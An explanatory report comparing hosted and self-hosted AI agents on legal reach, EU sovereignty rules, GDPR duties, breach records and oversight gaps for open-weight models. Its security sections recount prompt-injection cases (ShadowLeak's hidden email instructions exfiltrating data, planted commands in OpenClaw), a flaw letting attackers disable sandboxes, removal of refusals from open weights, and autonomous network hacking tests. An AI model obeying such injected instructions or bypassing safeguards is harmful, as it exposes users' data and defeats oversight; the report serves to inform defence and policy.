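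The Commission assigns each bidder a level on each of eight subjects, including ownership, legal exposure, data and AI, daily operations and the supply chain. A bidder that misses the required minimum on any subject is rejected. The rest receive a weighted score, in which the supply chain counts for 20 per cent and legal exposure for 10. A bidder that improves from half marks to full marks on legal exposure therefore gains 5 points out of 100, compared with 10 for the same improvement on the supply chain. Protection against foreign courts reaching the data therefore comes mainly from the minimum levels. A buyer concerned mainly with foreign warrants should look at the level for legal exposure, not the total score.

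In April 2026, OVHcloud announced that the Commission had selected its consortium with Clever Cloud and the Luxembourg company DEEP. The Canadian dispute was still going on when it won. Another successful consortium includes S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud technology, as Geraud de Lescazes told the National Assembly. The Commission evidently does not require every part to be European.

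France's certificate, SecNumCloud, is stricter about ownership. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards it only to providers based in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent individually or 39 per cent together. Google cannot qualify, so it licensed its technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. S3NS obtained a three-year certificate in December 2025, after five years of work. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, a company that Orange and Capgemini set up.

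AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, is separate from the rest of AWS, and European staff run its daily operations. AWS says the service would keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon owns it, so an American judge could ask whether ownership amounts to control of the data. The argument for control would be much weaker at S3NS.

The senators were not satisfied with the French hybrids either. They accepted that Bleu's operators would be immune to American law, but warned that an American supplier could still cut off the technology. An agent's owner faces the same risk with an American vendor's closed model, even if a French company holds all the logs.

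Governments also do not always follow their own rules. Since 2021, French ministries have had to choose a SecNumCloud service when they put sensitive data in a commercial cloud, and a law of May 2024 reinforced the requirement. Yet in 2025 the Senate inquiry found that Microsoft still hosted France's national health data platform six years after its launch, although the arrangement was supposed to last only two. The health ministry said that only Microsoft met all its requirements, but the senators, who had seen internal documents, thought speed and cost had mattered more. The education ministry had also just signed a large contract for Microsoft products.

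A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, could make such choices less of a national matter. The Commission announced the plan in April 2025, aiming to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to have a narrow set of highly critical public and private uses run on secure clouds based in the EU. Defining "based in the EU" is difficult because member states have already argued for years over whether an EU-wide security certificate for clouds should exclude foreign-owned providers, as France's does. Until the act becomes law, most private companies remain free to put their agents on any cloud.

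### When the owner holds the logs

If the French engineering firm moves the whole agent to a server in its own office, the American prosecutor has no cloud company to send the warrant to. The CLOUD Act's rule for remote computing covers only services offered "to the public", under the U.S. Code's definition, and a firm that runs an agent for itself does not offer such a service. The prosecutor would normally have to ask France for help, and a French judge or prosecutor would then deal with the firm directly.

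Investigators have to go to a physical office to search it, so a firm that keeps its machines there would at least know about the search. In 2021, Tom Burt, a Microsoft executive, told Congress how easily investigators can search hosted data without the firm knowing. ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year* quotes his complaint that to search a "virtual office", they serve a warrant on the cloud provider and obtain secrecy "through a boilerplate process".

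How much the owner can do with that knowledge depends on the type of order. A company that receives a demand for documents can usually ask a court to narrow or cancel it before handing anything over. With a search warrant, the company has no such chance, and its lawyers mostly have to argue afterwards about whether the police may use what they took. The police may also take the server itself. If it is the owner's only machine, the owner loses the agent too, whereas an agent hosted by a cloud company keeps running when the company copies the customer's logs.

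Foreign law can also still reach an owner who self-hosts but does business abroad. If the engineering firm has a New York office, an American court can demand records from the firm, including those in Paris, which again raises the question of whether the firm has "possession, custody, or control" of them. Investigators can also order the email provider to hand over messages the agent sent, or the chat platform to hand over the owner's instructions, and the owner may never hear about either order.

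If the owner rents the server, the provider can receive a warrant. The provider may be able to copy the disk or, with more effort, the memory of the running machine. Encrypting the disk with a key that only the owner holds protects the stored logs while the machine is off, but the key has to be in memory while the agent runs. Confidential computing makes that memory harder for the provider to read, though researchers have found weaknesses in it.

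### The owner's duties

A company that uses an agent on personal data is responsible for that data under the GDPR even if a vendor hosts everything. The vendor, however, secures the servers, deletes old sessions on a schedule and has staff who know how to answer a court order. If the company moves the agent to its own machines, it has to do all of this itself. A person who uses an agent only for household matters is exempt from the GDPR, but someone who uses the same agent to run a small business is not.

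The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. If a malicious extension copies the agent's logs, the company generally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may also have to tell the people affected. A company that never looks at its logs may not discover the breach for months, and the regulator can then ask whether its security was adequate.

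Deleting a person's data can be hard because an agent's work leaves copies in many places. If a former customer asks an online shop to erase their data, their name may appear in dozens of transcripts, a note the agent wrote to itself, last month's backup and the security system that receives a copy of every tool call. The shop has to find all of these or have a legal reason for keeping them. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a shop that runs Anthropic's self-hosted software has to delete old sessions itself.

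Keeping logs for only a short time leaves less for a thief to steal or a court to demand. It also leaves less evidence for an owner trying to find out why an agent did something strange, and the EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs for a minimum time. Thirty or ninety days may be a reasonable compromise for many small companies, but they should set the period before any dispute begins. Once a company expects a lawsuit in an American court, it has to stop deleting relevant records, much as OpenAI had to, and a judge can penalise it for continuing. Destroying logs after a police order arrives can be a crime.

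### If the model is still American

All this assumes the model also runs on the owner's machine. If the firm keeps the harness in Paris but calls an American vendor's model, each prompt sends part of the logs to the vendor, and the CLOUD Act applies to whatever the vendor keeps. A zero-retention contract helps a great deal, because it leaves little stored data to obtain with a warrant. It helps less with Anthropic's Covered Models, because Anthropic may keep prompts sent to them anyway.

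The firm also needs a legal basis for sending personal data to the United States. Many companies rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the Commission decided in 2023 that certified American companies protect personal data adequately. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Latombe, the politician who later chaired the National Assembly's inquiry, challenged the new one as a private citizen. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints was independent enough, and it judged American law as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider changes under President Trump. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025.

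If the framework ended, the firm could use standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. It would then have to assess whether American surveillance law undermines them, a difficult task for an engineering firm with a purchasing agent. Many companies got by this way between 2020 and 2023, when no framework was in force. To avoid the question, a firm can use a European vendor that keeps the prompts in Europe, or run an open-weight model on its own server.

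## The security record of self-hosted and hosted systems

An owner who moves an agent onto their own machine no longer leaves its logs with a vendor that a court could order to hand them over, but becomes responsible for keeping thieves out. Public records of particular breaches show what went wrong, how many people were affected, how long the repair took and who was in a position to notice. They don't show whether owners or vendors are breached more often. Some of the best-documented cases involve ordinary business software, such as email and document servers, because few companies had agents before 2025.

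### Open control panels

OpenClaw's harness includes a program called the gateway, which has a web page where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings. In late January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these control panels open to the internet. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated the case. The researcher could read credentials for the agents' connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher also got an agent to use its extensions by typing requests into the chat page, and gained full administrator rights inside its container. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, adds that some panels revealed entire private chat histories, and a few let strangers run commands on the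 host computer without logging in.

The cause was an unsafe default that automatically approved connections to the gateway from its own machine, on the assumption that only the owner could make them. But many owners had put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and passes it on. If the proxy ran on the same machine, every visitor's request seemed to come from that machine, and the gateway let the visitor in. O'Reilly (2026) fixed this on 26 January in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. The gateway now treats a forwarded request as coming from outside unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted.

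Sources also disagree about whether OpenClaw accepted connections from other machines by default. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that it accepted connections from any network, whereas *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that it listened only to its own machine. Both may be right. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer but listens on every network inside a container, which is how many people install software on rented servers. Docker, the usual container software, can also open a port that the owner thought the firewall had closed. OpenClaw's documentation says the gateway now refuses to start on an open network without a password or another login method. However, that documentation dates from autumn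 2026, when the project had already had months to tighten its settings, so earlier defaults may have been different.

PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's entry, labels the case an exercise, meaning that a researcher rather than a criminal carried it out. Nobody has published a count of owners who lost anything through an exposed control interface.

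### How many agents were exposed

Estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw agents range from about 21,000 to almost 500,000, partly because "exposed" can mean different things. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes agents that anyone can reach over the internet, agents that a scanner can recognise as OpenClaw, and agents that a stranger can use without logging in. Most of the published figures count recognisable agents. Most of those that Censys found still required an access token. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* puts the number that require no login at just over 900.

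Censys counted 21,639 agents on 31 January by searching for control panels whose web page title contained either of the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed any panel already named OpenClaw. Cruz reports over 30,000 in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, but this figure covers everything seen between 27 January and 8 February, including agents that were online for only part of that time.

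The figure of 135,000 comes from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security. Its report of 9 February listed 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says that the first 24 hours of scanning found more than 40,000, and that a public dashboard updated the count every 15 minutes. A press report on the same research, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, took its number from that running count. The count probably rose almost fivefold because the scan was still finding agents that had been there all along, or because the total included some that had since gone offline. The number of agents could hardly have grown that much in so short a time.

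At the end of March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported 63,070 live agents from its own search of Censys' data. CyberDesserts compares this with the 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53 per cent in six weeks as owners heeded the warnings. Some owners surely did, but the two figures come from different scanners, and the March search covered only four ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections) and only machines scanned since 30 March.

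A much higher figure from the same month and the same scanner makes the fall harder to believe. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys during an interview and found almost half a million agents, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times, which reposted the interview. *ASTELD* (2026) dates the figure to late March and adds that about 15,000 of these agents were directly exploitable. Maor's exact search isn't public, so no one can tell whether it was too broad or the search behind the lower figure was too narrow. Censys also misses some services. Durumeric et al. (2025) estimate that it sees 98 per cent of those on the ten most popular ports but only 62 per cent across all ports.

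| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control panels with either of the old names in the page title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | All agents seen in the period | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, report | Distinct addresses | 28,663 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, dashboard | Running total | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | Maor, using Censys | Unpublished search | Almost 500,000 |
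| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Four ports, recently scanned machines | 63,070 |

The evidence indicates that tens of thousands of OpenClaw agents, and perhaps many more, were reachable from the internet in early 2026. How many of them a stranger could have taken over is less certain. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on them. That is 45 per cent of 28,663, but SiliconANGLE reported the share as 63 per cent and SecurityScorecard reported it as 35.4 per cent.

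About half of the agents in the 31 March count ran on machines owned by three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The agents' owners ran the software but did not have physical custody of the machines.

### A flaw that needed no open port

An owner who kept the control panel off the internet could still have been attacked through a flaw known as CVE-2026-25253. The panel read the gateway's address from the link that opened the page and connected without checking it. An attacker could therefore make a link that contained the address of the attacker's own server. When the owner clicked it, the panel sent the owner's secret token to that server. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway, turn off the sandbox and confirmation requests, and run commands on the computer.

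According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. Firewalls generally allow browsers to make such connections. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

The project released a fix on 29 January, before the details became public in early February. In a 3 February assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA knew of a working demonstration but no real attacks, and judged that an attacker could not fully automate the method. A successful attack would give total control. OpenClaw has no central way to update every installation, so each owner had to install the fix, and many were slow to do so. HEAL Security repeats SecurityScorecard's finding that 78 per cent of exposed agents still ran versions from before the project took the name OpenClaw.

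Most reported problems with OpenClaw have had similarly ordinary causes. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses behind reports of security failures. Faulty logins and permissions accounted for 35.3 per cent and unintended exposure for 18.4 per cent. Injection, which includes hidden instructions that hijack the agent, accounted for 16.7 per cent, and unsafe execution, including malicious extensions, for 11.7 per cent. These percentages cover only reported problems, and people are more likely to report some kinds than others.

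### Exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. It has no login of its own, because it normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But its official container setup opens it to every network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same so they can reach the model from another device.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all IPv4 internet addresses daily for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server, but only about 13,000 on an average day and 16,059 on the last. A quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with Censys, found 175,108 over 293 days. Headlines that use these totals make the number of open servers look about ten times as large as it is at any one moment.

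Xu and colleagues tracked five known flaws in these servers and found that only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of vulnerable addresses had upgraded by the end of the year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the count misses servers that moved to a new address before upgrading. Even so, the most common version overall dated from 2024 and had a flaw that lets attackers run their own programs. The vulnerable share fell for some flaws, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

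A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can run prompts at the owner's expense and may be able to delete the owner's models. SentinelLABS calls tool support, which 48 per cent of the servers advertise, the most serious risk. That seems overstated, because access to a model server does not necessarily include access to the software that carries out the model's tool requests. The danger is greater if the server also searches the owner's documents.

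Server owners are often hard to warn. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. But Xu and colleagues traced nearly half of their observations to ten cloud and hosting companies, which could notify their customers.

### The SharePoint attacks

Microsoft sells SharePoint, a document-sharing system, both as software that companies run on their own servers and as a hosted service. Attacks on SharePoint in July 2025 therefore allow an unusually direct comparison of the two.

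Microsoft had issued patches for two SharePoint flaws on 8 July, but attackers found a way around them. On 18 July, the Dutch security company Eye Security noticed attacks on servers around the world. On 20 July, Microsoft began releasing patches that worked, and it covered the last unpatched supported version a day later. Eye Security eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China, one of which also installed ransomware.

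The attackers had copied cryptographic keys from the servers, so they could get back in even after the owner installed the patch, unless the owner also replaced the keys. A small organisation that installed the patch but did not read the rest of the instructions might have remained vulnerable for weeks.

Microsoft said the hosted version, SharePoint Online, was not affected. Its customers had nothing to install and no keys to replace. This is good evidence that a vendor's hosted version of a product can escape an attack on the version customers run themselves, but it concerns only one product and one flaw.

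### Breaches at hosted services

In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group began reading customers' mail on Microsoft's hosted email service. The group forged login tokens with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's servers accept it for business and government accounts too.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found in its April 2024 review that the group had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Secretary of Commerce. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board concluded that the breach was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft, which had stopped replacing such keys and had no alarm that detected the forged tokens. Microsoft never established how the group obtained the key.

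The State Department discovered the breach in June 2023, after the group had been reading mail for about six weeks. It could do so because it paid for a more expensive licence with detailed access logs and had written its own alert. Customers on cheaper licences had no such logs, though Microsoft later made more of them available at no extra charge. Organisations that ran their own Exchange mail servers were not exposed to the forged tokens, but attackers had broken into tens of thousands of those servers in 2021 through flaws in the software.

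The August 2025 breach of Salesloft's Drift involved an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held access tokens for the companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records, so that it could record these conversations there. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repositories in the spring, then into Drift's cloud account, where they stole the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which had also given Drift broad access.

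Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which cut off the attackers' access to every victim's Salesforce account. But each customer had to work out what the stolen records contained and replace any passwords in them. Many could do this fairly well because Salesforce had logged the attackers' queries. The thefts had looked to Salesforce like requests from an application that the customer had approved.

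Customers could not have seen the theft in ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers at the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT research agent that could read a user's Gmail account. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to look through the inbox, the agent read the instructions, collected personal details from other messages, added them to a web address and opened it. The request went out from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so no firewall or monitoring program there could record it.

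OpenAI fixed the problem in early August, about seven weeks after the report, and users did not have to do anything. No criminal is known to have used it, although customers had no way to check. The same trick can work on an agent running on the owner's computer. MITRE describes how researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page with hidden instructions to plant lasting commands in OpenClaw, which could then take further commands from a remote server. But that traffic leaves through the owner's network, where the owner may be able to detect it.

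The OpenClaw exposures are probably the most serious documented failure of self-hosted agents in 2026. One of the largest failures of a hosted system was at Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages to each other. In late January, Wiz found that Moltbook's database let anyone read the login tokens of about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. Anyone could also alter posts. Many OpenClaw owners had connected their agents to Moltbook, so a stranger could have used the site to send instructions to thousands of agents running on their owners' machines. The developer fixed the flaw within hours of learning about it.

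### How the cases compare

| Case | Main cause | Known extent | Repair | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Unsafe defaults and a flaw in the control panel | Tens of thousands reachable, victims unknown | Patch within days, but many owners did not install it | The owner, and anyone with a scanner |
| Ollama, 2025–26 | No login | About 13,000 servers a day, victims unknown | At most 2.9% of addresses upgraded | The owner, and anyone with a scanner |
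| SharePoint, 2025 | Software flaw and an incomplete patch | Over 400 systems | Working patches in about three days, then new keys on each server | The owner and security companies |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Stolen signing key | 22 organisations, over 500 people | One central fix, after about six weeks of spying | Microsoft, and customers with costly logs |
| Drift, 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Over 700 organisations | Tokens cancelled 12 days after the thefts began | Salesforce and its customers |
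| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Hidden instructions in email | No known victims | One central fix, about seven weeks after the report | OpenAI |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Open database | About 1.5 million tokens exposed | Hours after the report | Moltbook, and researchers who tested it |

Once vendors acted, they fixed these problems for all their customers. But they were not always quick to find them, and in three of the four hosted cases a customer or outside researchers reported the problem. Anthropic's delay in noticing its own agent's false police tip is a milder example of the same weakness. Patches for self-hosted software usually came quickly, but some owners took a long time to install them.

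Custody also affected how much a victim could find out after a breach. A company with its own SharePoint server could copy the disk and give it to investigators, while Microsoft's email customers had only the logs that Microsoft chose to keep and provide. However, some people who host their own systems probably don't read their logs, such as those who leave an Ollama server open to the internet for six months.

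### What the statistics can support

These cases don't show whether self-hosting an agent is riskier. Calculating a breach rate requires knowing how many systems could have been breached, and no one knows how many people run OpenClaw. Many installations sit behind home routers, where scanners can't detect them. Chen and colleagues collected 83 incident reports and 91 disclosed vulnerabilities for the OpenClaw ecosystem by 18 March 2026, but they say that stronger claims about how common the problems are would need more complete data.

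Failures of self-hosted and hosted systems also become public in different ways. Anyone can scan the internet for open control panels, but outsiders cannot scan the inside of a vendor's network. A hosted breach becomes known when the vendor announces it, a customer notices or the stolen data appears somewhere. Any simple count therefore makes self-hosted systems look worse than they are. But a break-in at one person's home agent may go unnoticed, while a breach like Drift produces hundreds of public notices.

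Companies that sell security products publish most of the remaining figures. Daftari cites IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, which puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to the report, one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", and more than 20 per cent of organisations reported breaches that targeted AI models or applications. IBM is one of these companies, and it bases this annual study on organisations that have had a breach. Its figures can help a company estimate what a breach might cost, but they don't show how likely one is or whether the company should host its own agents.

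Insurers are better placed to calculate rates, because they know how many policies they have sold and which customers claim. Some have reported more claims from customers who run their own remote-access equipment than from those who don't. But insurers have a commercial interest, since they sell security advice and want customers to reduce claims. A firm with old equipment may also have other weaknesses. The figures, like the SharePoint and Ollama evidence, still support the narrower conclusion that poorly maintained equipment open to the internet is dangerous.

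A fair comparison would follow similar firms with hosted and self-hosted agents for several years and have the same investigators examine both groups. Without such a study, the record is good evidence of how security failures happen and how they are fixed, but poor evidence of how often they occur in each kind of system.

### Concentrated and scattered failures

Even with perfect rates, an average would leave out how many victims are hit at once. Invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose 1,000 firms all use one hosted agent service, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker breaks into it and reaches every customer. The expected number of victims is

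1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year.

In 99 years out of 100 there are no victims, and in the remaining year there are 1,000. Now suppose each firm runs its own agent and has a 3 per cent chance of a breach, independent of the others. The expected number is

1,000 × 0.03 = 30 a year.

The actual number would fall between about 20 and 40 in most years. It would almost never be zero and would never come close to 1,000.

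A single firm that cares only about its own risk should choose the shared host, where that risk is 1 per cent rather than 3. A government might still prefer the scattered arrangement. If the firms are hospitals, investigators and neighbouring hospitals can help 30 victims spread over a year, but not 1,000 in the same week. A skilled attacker also has much more to gain from breaching the shared host. But such a breach need not reach every customer. A vendor can give groups of customers separate keys and servers, and the thieves of Microsoft's signing key read the mail of only 22 organisations.

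The calculation for separate machines assumes that their failures are independent, which is unrealistic if the firms run the same software. Suppose each firm has a 1.8 per cent chance of a breach from its own mistakes, such as a weak password. In addition, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that attackers find a flaw in the common software and break into 600 of the firms before they install the patch. A year with such a flaw has about 607 victims, the 600 plus 1.8 per cent of the other 400. The expected number is then

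0.98 × 18 + 0.02 × 607 ≈ 30 a year.

The average is the same as before, but the risk of a very bad year is not.

| Arrangement | Expected victims a year | Usual year | Bad year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared host | 10 | 0 | 1,000, once in 100 years | 99 |
| Separate machines, independent failures | 30 | About 20 to 40 | Little worse than usual | 5 |
| Separate machines, common software | 30 | About 18 | About 607, once in 50 years | 83 |

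The standard deviation measures how much the yearly number varies around its average. When separate machines run the same software, the number varies almost as much as it does with a single shared host, even though no attacker has broken into a shared service.

The figure of 600 is a reasonable guess. When Ollama's developers released a fix for a flaw that bypassed its access checks, 61 per cent of the open servers with a readable version number were running an older version, according to Xu and colleagues. Two months later, the share was still 41 per cent. Servers can also share flaws in the models they run. SentinelLABS found one compressed model format on 48 per cent of servers, and warns that a flaw in how such models process text could affect a large share of those servers at once. Attackers who exploited a common flaw in SharePoint reached servers on several continents within days.

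Faster patching would reduce the number of victims in the bad year. Automatic updates can help, although an attacker who takes over the update system can reach every machine that trusts it. Keeping agents off the public internet may do more. If only 60 of the 600 vulnerable firms had a machine that strangers could reach, an attack that relied on scanning for open ports would hit only those 60. CVE-2026-25253 could get past that precaution, but the attacker needed each owner to click a link.

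## What oversight loses when open-weight agents run in private

When an agent's model, harness and log are all on one machine behind a home router, internet scans don't detect it, and outsiders see only what the agent does on other people's systems.

### What remains of each power

A vendor starts enforcing its rules from a user's account, but the developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to check. The site that distributes the weights may record who downloaded them, but people also pass copies to one another, and a download does not show that anyone ran the model. No one can ask the user for proof of identity, ban them, or link ten agents to one person through a payment card.

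Vendors can also treat risky customers differently. OpenAI makes its Astra models refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and looks at more context when it monitors those users. This should help against attackers who split an operation into innocent-looking tasks, as the 2025 spies did with Claude. On a private machine, only the owner can connect the tasks.

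Refusals are the one safeguard that comes with the weights. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many open-weight models also refuse such requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove this safeguard or download a copy with it already removed.

The log is on the owner's disk, and the owner can delete it. Without records like those Anthropic had of the 2025 campaign, investigators have to seize a machine or wait for someone to make a mistake. Some victims may never hear about the attack, because only the attackers have a list of targets.

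No vendor can cut off a private agent by refusing its calls to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old copies, which keep working, and the people most likely to misuse them have the least reason to switch. Outside services can cancel the agent's access to them, but the agent keeps running.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people run AI models. Fifteen already have working technology at a major commercial provider, but they count as ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A private owner is both the deployer and the user. Ansari treats local running as a gap in what these methods cover and does not rate it separately. The main legal thresholds have a similar gap. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training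 took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but no threshold applies to the computing power someone uses to run it.

### Who has enough memory

The main practical limit on running a model privately is memory. The weights alone need

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At four bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 GB of memory for its weights, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. Four bits is a common compromise between size and quality. At 16 bits the smaller model would need 140 GB, and below four bits the answers usually get noticeably worse.

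| Machine | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Approximate launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming-class graphics card | 24 GB | 48 billion parameters | $1,600 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 256 billion | $4,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest 2025 version | 512 GB | About 1 trillion | $9,500 |
| Server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators | 1,440 GB | 2.9 trillion | $500,000 |

The third column is an upper limit, because the session's history and the other software need memory too. Memory has become more expensive since these machines came out, so the prices are only a rough guide.

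A hobbyist can run a model with 70 billion parameters on a DGX Spark, but the leading open models are much larger. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. That would leave only 40 GB free on the server in the table, too little for many long sessions. If its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about the same size, a firm that wants to run it comfortably needs a second server or newer accelerators. That is a large purchase for a small business but an ordinary one for a bank, and a successful ransomware gang could also afford it. A firm can rent the servers instead, but then a compute provider has custody of them and a record of the customer.

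Someone willing to wait can run a large model on cheaper hardware. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it needs 550 GB of memory, but it uses only about 55 billion of them for each token. The machine therefore reads about 27.5 GB of weights per token. An ordinary server without accelerators might read 400 GB a second from its memory, which allows at most 400 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 14.5 tokens a second. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens during a task would spend more than 11 minutes writing them, and reading long prompts would add a lot to that. This is tolerable for a job that can run overnight, but very slow for someone attacking hundreds of targets at once.

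Governments can buy thousands of accelerators, run thousands of agents at once, retrain the model for their own purposes and keep inspectors out. Ansari rated none of the twenty methods adequate against a capable state that deploys the model itself.

### How far open models lag

Anyone who wants the most capable model still has to use a vendor, but the open models are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

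Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, even without meaning to, so open models may be further behind on real work than their public scores suggest.

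Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. According to Anthropic, Zhipu researchers had tried to extract hacking skills from Claude. How much that contributed to GLM-5.3 is unknown, but if such extraction works, a vendor's defences against it affect how far open models lag behind closed ones.

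All these figures compare open models with models the public can use, and the leading companies may have had better ones in private for some time. The figures also cover only the largest open models. Those that fit on a hobbyist's single graphics card are further behind, though they keep improving.

### What the lag means for hacking

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results that show what may be coming. It had tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

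| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

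OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of November 2026. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear in May or June 2027. If the lag is instead three months, as on general benchmarks, it would appear in February. An open-weight model able to break into this network could come sooner, because it would only have to match the older GPT-6 Astra.

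The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results do not reflect public use. This limitation is important for a hosted model but much less so for an open-weight one, because anyone with the weights can run the model without safeguards on their own machines.

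The lag between closed and open-weight models could grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their best weights, or if closed vendors get better at preventing others from copying their models' skills. It could also shrink. In the meantime, it gives defenders some months to use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can run anything comparable in private.

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open model, GLM-5.3, had caught up with Mythos and that little had changed in the month or more since its weights came out. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and is no longer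 sure that "fine" is the right word for what is coming.

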